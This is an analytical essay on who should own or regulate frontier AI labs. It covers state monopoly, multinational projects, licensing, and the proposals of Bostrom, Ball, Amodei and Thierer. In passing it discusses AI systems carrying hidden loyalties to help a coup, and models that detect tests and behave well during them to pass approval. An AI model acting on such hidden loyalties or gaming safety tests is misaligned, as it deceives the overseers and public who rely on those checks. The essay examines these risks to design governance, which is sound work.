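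*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over even an established democracy. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone, and the system could pass that loyalty on to successors it helps to build. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

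A state monopoly makes sole access more likely, because one organization controls all the country's frontier models. It also makes open loyalty easier to arrange, because a head of government can already give orders to the army and the civil service. A company's chief executive can't give those orders, and would have more use for a hidden loyalty in the AI that the company sells to the army and the civil service.

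In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrowed Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They warned that AGI could push a country out of the corridor, either by giving the state new means of surveillance and control or by making private groups too powerful for the state to govern.

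### The same power in a company

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, which also published the paper on coups, considers the most extreme version of this possibility. If AI one day improves AI so quickly that its owner gets far ahead of everyone else (an intelligence explosion), the first project to build AGI could in practice govern the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival, although the note calls this speculative.

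A private company is the least likely of the possible builders to get that far, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Nobody has the same power over a government's own project, although foreign countries could threaten it. On its own, this is a good argument for leaving AI development to private companies.

Forethought nevertheless considers a government project more desirable if AGI might lead to a world government. Corporate boards weren't designed or tested for governing political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, or ignore it once the AGI works. Even an obedient chief executive would answer to shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought also expects the government to step in anyway, and thinks a project set up in haste would be worse than one that governments had planned. That last reason supports planning a takeover more than carrying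 one out now. Forethought doesn't claim in the note that a government project is best overall.

| Check | What it can do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **On a government owner** | | |
| Elections | Replace the president and members of Congress | They come every two to six years, and AI can change a lot in one |
| Courts | Stop an illegal use | Somebody has to know about the use and sue |
| Legislature | Cut funding or change the law | The president's party may control it |
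| Free press | Expose abuse | Sources who reveal secrets risk prison |
| **On a company** | | |
| Shareholders | Replace the board or sell their shares | Founders may hold most of the votes, and abuse may be profitable |
| Competitors | Offer everyone else AI that is as good | One lab may be far ahead |
| Regulators | Fine the company or block a release | They may know less than the company does |
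| Staff | Refuse, resign or warn the public | AI workers may replace them |

Courts, legislatures and newspapers can act against a company as well as a government, so a private lab faces nearly every check in the table. A state monopoly has no competitors or outside shareholders, and its regulator belongs to the same government. However, a government that obeys the law has to hold elections, while nobody outside a company can vote out its chief executive. A president and a chief executive who work together could get round many of the checks on both of them, whoever owns the lab.

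### Safeguards inside a public owner

Supporters of public ownership can reply that a government could build new checks into the project, such as an independent board to approve major decisions, like the commission in the Sanders bill. Such boards depend heavily on rules about who can dismiss their members. A 1914 law gives members of the Federal Trade Commission the same protection against dismissal that the Sanders bill would give its commissioners, but in March 2025 President Trump removed both Democratic members. One of them sued, and the Supreme Court let the removal take effect while the case continued. In January 2025 Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from inside. A judge later found the dismissals illegal but didn't reinstate them.

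Splitting the encryption key would make it physically harder for one person to take the models. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, the president, the congressional leadership and a court, so that nobody could unlock the weights alone. This achieves little if the president can fire all the keyholders. It also protects a stored model much better than a running one, because a model has to be unlocked to be useful, and the people who control the data centre may then be able to copy it or give it orders. If any single keyholder can refuse to unlock the model, the country might also be unable to use it during an attack.

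Congress can demand documents, question officials and withhold funding, but members can only ask about what they know. In March 2013, a senator asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "not wittingly". Three months later, leaked documents showed that the agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk. Some members of the intelligence committees already knew, but secrecy rules kept them from telling the public. In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that the law didn't authorize the programme, nine years after a secret court had first approved it.

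Public rules for the AI itself might restrain a government more than any committee could. If the government published what its models may and may not do, and trained them to refuse to help anyone seize power, they could refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened officials do. But the training might not match the published rules, and outsiders could check only if they were allowed to test the models. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as illegal, and in a government that is often the president's own lawyers. Disclosure also might not cover the systems where abuse would be most dangerous. An order that Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to agencies show their neutrality by disclosing things like the instructions they give the model, but it allows exceptions for national security systems.

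The last proposal is to give Congress and the courts their own access to the best models. With enough AI workers, a committee could read two million pages of agency records in an afternoon. But if the executive branch ran the models, it could give the committee a weaker version, see its questions, or cut off its access during a dispute. Congress would be safer buying from a private lab, which it couldn't do under a state monopoly. Congress also might not pay for the access, since it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money.

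The safeguards work best when different people control them, and at least some of those people have to be beyond the president's reach. If each of the five safeguards had a 30% chance of failing and they failed independently, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.2%. But one president with a loyal majority in Congress might be able to fire the board, replace the keyholders, avoid hearings, rewrite the rules and limit access. The chance of losing all five would then be much closer to 30%.

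### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government's main body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, doesn't meet that condition. President Trump announced it on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

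The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that part of the task force's purpose was to prevent too much regulation.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it asked the president's science advisers to report on several risks, including "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders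 told AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports or a "failure to take responsibility".

The task force has no known powers of its own. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, described it as focusing on how to use current law to make the companies behave responsibly. The June export controls on Fable 5 showed that current law can be powerful. But the task force is also meant to put into practice the accord that the heads of six AI companies signed in September, which is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

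The task force might work well as a coordinator, but it would be a poor watchdog over a state-owned lab. All four of its leaders work in the executive branch. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael works for the Pentagon, and these organizations would probably want the best models for themselves. Michael also negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memo against it, so a lab might hesitate to report its mistakes to the system he is building.

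The members do disagree. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models, while Michael was wary of slowing the companies down. Such arguments can improve a decision, but they don't limit a president who can settle them. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" about the need to win.

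Kupor also defended the lack of new rules, arguing that fixed legislation could soon be out of date. Kupor and other officials expect outside audits and direct reports to company boards to provide much of the oversight, because these have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells the board that a model is unsafe and the company tells investors the opposite, the investors can sue. The threat of a lawsuit may discipline a listed company like Anthropic, but it would disappear under full public ownership because a state lab has no investors who could sue.

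In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expected Clayton to let the companies set up a body to regulate themselves. Clayton had overseen the brokers' self-regulator as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thought nobody would trust six companies to define safety alone, so the body would need members from hospitals, banks, government AI labs and public-interest groups. These members could object in public or appeal to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. A state lab could also have outside members with the same right to object publicly, if secrecy rules allowed it.

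### Whom the public trusts

Americans don't have much confidence in either possible owner. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The difference is too small to settle who should own advanced AI, and Pew didn't ask about ownership.

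Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 US adults, 44% trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively and 47% didn't. Among Republicans, whose party had just taken the White House, 54% trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. Public ownership would outlast any one president, so supporters who trust the current government should also consider whether they would trust the next one.

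These results are compatible with the support for moving half of the AI companies' stock into a public fund, because people can want the money without trusting officials to run the labs.

People abroad trust the US government even less. When Pew asked the same question in 24 other countries in early 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 55% for their own government. An American state monopoly would make decisions for people who can't vote in American elections and mostly don't trust the United States to regulate AI.

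### Ownership by several countries

A coalition of governments could own the project together, so that each has a reason to stop the others from misusing it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out such a plan in detail, although its author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to do the work, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

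The plan projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the shareholders split that cost in proportion to their shares, they would pay the following amounts.

| Shareholder | Share of the project | Part of a $1 trillion training run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $520 billion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | $150 billion |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10%, given to them | $100 billion, which somebody else has to pay |
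| Later members, including companies | 23% | $230 billion |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, just enough. The requirement for six founders is the stronger protection, because any four could block a major decision, however few shares they held. But the United States could also block anything, and a president would have good reason to call a dangerous decision routine.

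The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding countries, six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. American soldiers could still occupy the half on American soil, so the protection depends heavily on the switches working in time. But a government could also use a switch by mistake or in a quarrel. If each of nine governments could use one alone, and had a 2% chance a year of doing so, the project would have a 17% chance of a shutdown every year.

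The model for this is Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested in the system and voted according to their shares. The United States, through a private company called Comsat, started with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members. The first terms were temporary. The permanent ones took effect in 1973 and capped any member at 40% of the votes, so the United States gave up its majority. The Soviet Union stayed out and started a rival network. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

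Forethought also wants temporary terms for AGI, because people will design a better way to govern it with more thought and the AI's help. But a country that controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might see no reason to renegotiate, whereas the United States couldn't use a satellite to escape the next negotiation.

The founding countries would be democracies by design. Their votes would be weighted because equal votes for each country would give people in small countries far more power than Americans. The votes would also be fixed so that a country couldn't gain more by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people. Forethought argues that most of the gain comes from moving beyond a single ruler. Going from one person in charge to 100 million represented multiplies the number of people by 100 million, while going from there to the whole world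 multiplies it by less than 100. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

The billions of people left out may not find those figures reassuring. Their governments might steal the weights, rush their own projects or even attack the data centres. The plan therefore offers countries that stop frontier training cheap access to the AI, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. It also excludes Taiwan from the founding members to make it easier for China to join later. The project is meant to calm the AI race, but it could intensify it if China refused to accept an arrangement that the United States mostly controls.

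The US government might join to share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold things it needs, such as the Dutch machines that make the most advanced chips. But more countries mean more bureaucracy and more places from which a spy could steal secrets. Forethought thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is near, but expects they probably won't. Even if they did, they would have to give up sole control of AGI just when they thought it was about to become most valuable.

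## Heavy regulation with private ownership

Governments already make private companies get permission before they sell a new medicine, fly a new type of aircraft or run a nuclear reactor. Heavy regulation would treat AI labs the same way, and the Treasury wouldn't have to spend $2 trillion to buy one.

### From training to release

Suppose a lab wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. Under a full permit system, it would notify the regulator before the run and submit a risk assessment covering what the model might be able to do, how the lab would guard the weights and which test results would make it stop. After training, outside testers would try to get the model to write malware, help with a bioweapon or evade its monitors. The regulator would then approve the model for staff, selected customers or the public. Once the model was in use, the lab would have to report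 serious incidents, and the regulator could withdraw its approval. A lab that skipped a step would pay a fine or lose its permission to train.

The effect of regulation depends heavily on what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. At the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law in 1962, and companies now have to wait for the FDA's approval. An understaffed AI regulator would let dangerous models through by missing deadlines under the old rule, and would delay harmless ones under the new rule.

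Tests also pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of those but also fail 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would refuse 17 models, 9 of them safe, and approve 2 dangerous ones. If models learned to detect tests and behave well during them, and the tests caught only 40% of the dangerous ones, the regulator would approve 6 dangerous models. It would therefore still need to monitor models after approving them. Withdrawing approval only works if the lab hasn't published the weights.

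Fines can work where liability fails. If a lab gained the $5 billion in the earlier example by skipping the permit, and had a 50% chance of getting caught, a fine of more than $10 billion would make the expected penalty larger than the gain. A large lab could afford a fine of that size.

### Drug approval and utility regulation

The FDA makes a company prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. A frontier model can be out of date within a year, so copying that timetable would amount to a ban. But most of that time goes on trials in people, and testing software is much faster. An AI regulator could also skip the proof of effectiveness, because customers can judge for themselves whether a model writes good code.

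A drug stays the same after approval, but Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers update their models' weights almost every week. A regulator would therefore have to decide which updates need a new permit. In his essay, Amodei preferred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as the main model for regulating AI.

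Utility regulation deals with monopoly rather than hidden danger. A commission typically lets an electricity company charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on its investment. It also imposes a duty to serve, so the company can't turn away a paying customer without good reason.

Suppose a regulator allows an AI lab a 10% return on its $100 billion of data centres. With running costs of $20 billion a year, the lab could collect $30 billion a year from customers. If it can raise money at 7%, every extra $10 billion of data centres brings its shareholders $300 million a year, whether or not anybody needs the capacity. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overbuild in 1962. It would work against regulators if they wanted the industry to slow down.

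A duty to serve all customers would stop a dominant lab from cutting off a competitor or a customer whose politics it disliked, but it would conflict with restricting a model with strong hacking abilities to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. As long as several labs sell similar models, the government has little need to set their prices. If one lab pulled far ahead, the government might want to regulate it as a utility and also require a safety permit, with the permit taking priority over the duty to serve.

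### The rules in December 2026

No US law requires a lab to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The federal government came fairly close in May 2026, when a draft order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. President Trump canceled the signing ceremony over fears that the order would reduce America's advantage, according to The Next Web.

The order that Trump did sign, on June 2, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It encourages labs to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models, and expressly says that it creates no licensing or permit system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency decide which models count as frontier models,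 and labs can submit those up to 30 days before releasing them (Roll Call, 2026). The White House said that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding), but it blocked Fable 5 later that month.

The administration finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A lab can legally decline the review, but few would feel free to after the Fable 5 episode. The arrangement has some of the burdens of licensing without its protections, since a lab can't easily challenge a decision made under unpublished rules.

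Three states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

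| | Main requirement | Outside check | Does a release need approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order | None; labs may offer early access | Voluntary testing, up to 30 days before release | No |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | None required | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents faster | None required | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two | Yearly audit, from 2028 | No |

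Under the state laws, the public would learn a good deal about how a lab makes decisions, but the lab would still make them. The Illinois audits come closest to outside control, but a yearly audit may take place months after a release, when a newer model has already replaced the one the auditors are studying. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, one five-thousandth of the $5 billion in the example.

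The voluntary accord from September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei had supported the three state laws as a first step. In the June essay, Amodei went further and proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block any release that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that could make the other three worse. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law and rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

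*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles. Labs would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or commercial release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee. A much stronger new model would have to go through a waiting period before it could help build its successors, and another rule would limit how fast the whole industry advances. Because officials could stop a training run, the plan covers risks that arise before release, which the June version mostly did not address.

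Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That would slow a lab only a little if it needed a year to build each model. But if AI researchers could build a better model every month, a 90-day wait would make each improvement take about four months to feed into the next one, instead of one month. The rule would therefore slow development most when progress was fastest. Its weak point is that it applies only if the new model has "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could build a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them triggered the wait.

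Stanton reports that Anthropic already makes each new model wait 14 days before it does such research, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what the race model would predict, because a lab that waits alone falls behind.

David Sacks, now a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. The race model is a fairly good reply to that argument, but not to the charge of capture, since the labs could sincerely want a binding rule and also profit from it.

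If complying cost $100 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a startup with $500 million would spend 20%. A high threshold would remove most of this disadvantage for smaller companies. If the rules covered only companies whose training runs cost at least $1 billion, compliance would add at most 10% to the cost of one such run. The speed limit would also hurt the leading labs most, because the labs behind them could use the time to catch up.

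Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns developers who give their models away. The June proposal would let the government reverse a release, which is impossible once the weights are public. A strict regulator might therefore never approve a free frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the competitors that Schneier and Sanders think are already hurting their business. Safety may justify that loss of competition, but the two companies shouldn't decide whether it does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favours regulation and warns against leaving its design to them.

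Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised a bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the administration would veto it, and supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

### What the regulator knows and whom it serves

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. AI labs design the models, run most of the tests and can pay experts far more than an agency can. Amodei conceded this knowledge gap in his June essay and used it to explain why Anthropic had asked only for transparency at first.

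Embedded evaluators would narrow the information gap because they could see a worrying result the day it came in, instead of reading about it in an application months later. But their access helps only if staff talk to them. The detention contractor ESMOR, for example, told its guards not to share information with the officials on site.

Ownership gives a government slightly more power than regulation does, because an owner can dismiss a manager who hides a bad result, while a regulator can only fine the company or withhold a permit. But the government would still have to find out that the manager hid something, and a minister is no better than a regulator at judging a training run. Managers of a state lab would also have reasons to hide bad news, such as protecting next year's budget.

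Companies can capture their regulator without bribing anyone. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom the R Street Institute quotes, wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes "to identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a new scheduled airline and granted none. Kahn concluded that nobody could reform the board and helped abolish it.

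Kahn's explanation applies even more strongly to an owner than to a regulator, because an owner is directly responsible for how the company performs. Public ownership would remove the private shareholders who pay for lobbying, but regulators have also been lenient with publicly owned water utilities and power plants. An agency that only judges safety and has no duty to keep the industry healthy is a better protection. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

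### Bostrom's open company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the race model, has proposed opening up the ownership of private labs instead of nationalizing them. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one or more AGI companies that sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rival powers such as China. Each country's stake might be limited to, say, 20%. A company's host government would regulate it and could block its products or halt its research, but would promise not to nationalize it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign owners to sell.

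Because governments break promises, the company would spread its data centres over several countries. Foreign governments could also hold keys that could together shut down its data centres in the United States. For example, the machines might stop only if six of nine countries withheld their signals, so that no single government could switch them off by mistake or in a quarrel.

Bostrom had several reasons for preferring this to nationalization. Property law is old and well tested, while a state AGI project would have to build new institutions quickly. Powerful people who owned shares would resist a seizure. A foreign government that shared in the profits would have somewhat less reason to race or to sabotage the project. The company and the government would limit each other's power. Private investors would supply the money, and the plan would not need a treaty.

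Bostrom also argued that private ownership would be fairer to the world than an American state project. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the American state would exclude the other 95.8%. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally, while Bostrom estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

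That difference is real but small, and it doesn't show who gains. A German with a pension fund would do better under Bostrom's plan, and an American with no savings would do worse. A farmer in Malawi with no savings would own nothing either way, unless a government or charity bought shares for the farmer. Votes could also be distributed much less equally than money. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and the founders' shares carry 1,000.

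Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 moved the company closer to half of this plan. Many more people can now buy a claim on the company's profits, but the founders still hold their special voting share.

The plan is also hard to combine with heavy regulation. Investors want protection from expropriation, but a regulator who blocks a company's best model for three years may cost them as much as a seizure would. Spreading data centres abroad gives spies more places to attack. Bostrom doubted that ordinary rule-making could keep up if AI began improving very fast. Officials would then need to meet the company's leaders regularly, sit inside the company or join an oversight board. Bostrom acknowledged that this could end in a public-private partnership or soft nationalization, which would leave the company private mainly in that investors owned the profits.

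### Ball's private regulators

Ball would hand the detailed work to private organizations. The government would license and supervise several of them, and a lab could choose to have one certify that the lab met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, nobody could bring a tort claim (a civil suit for damages) against the lab over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, would still apply.

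Ball thought different approaches to governing AI should compete, because nobody yet knows which is best and a central regulator would adapt too slowly. The certifiers would examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. Thresholds based on a model's size go out of date, and Ball noted that many would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

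Labs might pick the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Ball included safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and a government could go further by assigning certifiers to labs at random.

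The legal protection could also weaken a deterrent. A certified lab might no longer have to fear being bankrupted by a lawsuit over a disaster caused by a customer's misuse, and preventing one would then depend entirely on the certifier. If courts rarely blamed labs for what their customers did, the protection would be worth little and few labs would seek certification. The most reckless lab might stay out in either case.

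Amodei's plan would also allow private testers, but it would make testing compulsory and leave the power to block a model with the government. This fixes the biggest weakness in Ball's scheme, but it requires the central authority Ball wanted to avoid.

### Thierer's case against both

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects public ownership and permit systems for much the same reason. Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work because thousands of people can try them, and that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. If companies needed approval first, Thierer expects they would focus on pleasing officials, and established firms would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Thierer would rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and thinks the United States will stay ahead of China by remaining more open.

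The airline history that Thierer uses is a good reply to part of this. Congress abolished the board that controlled fares and routes, but it kept the FAA, which certifies aircraft. Fares fell, new airlines entered, and flying became much safer. A government can therefore require safety approval without setting prices or choosing which companies succeed, though it has to resist adding those powers later.

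Trial and error also works best when the people who make a mistake suffer for it, but most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders.

Thierer's argument about free speech is harder to answer. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the US broadcasting regulator, threatened to revoke stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. An official who licensed AI models could put similar pressure on a lab whose chatbot criticized the president, perhaps just by delaying its next application. Public ownership would make this easier still, since the official could give the lab orders directly. Thierer notes that the administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

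Amodei's June proposal tried to limit this danger by confining the government to four specific risks and requiring protection against political favouritism. Deadlines, written reasons and quick appeals to a court would also help. None of this would stop a determined president, but such a president doesn't need a licensing law to act against a company. The government had no permit system in 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models and a supply chain label against the whole company.
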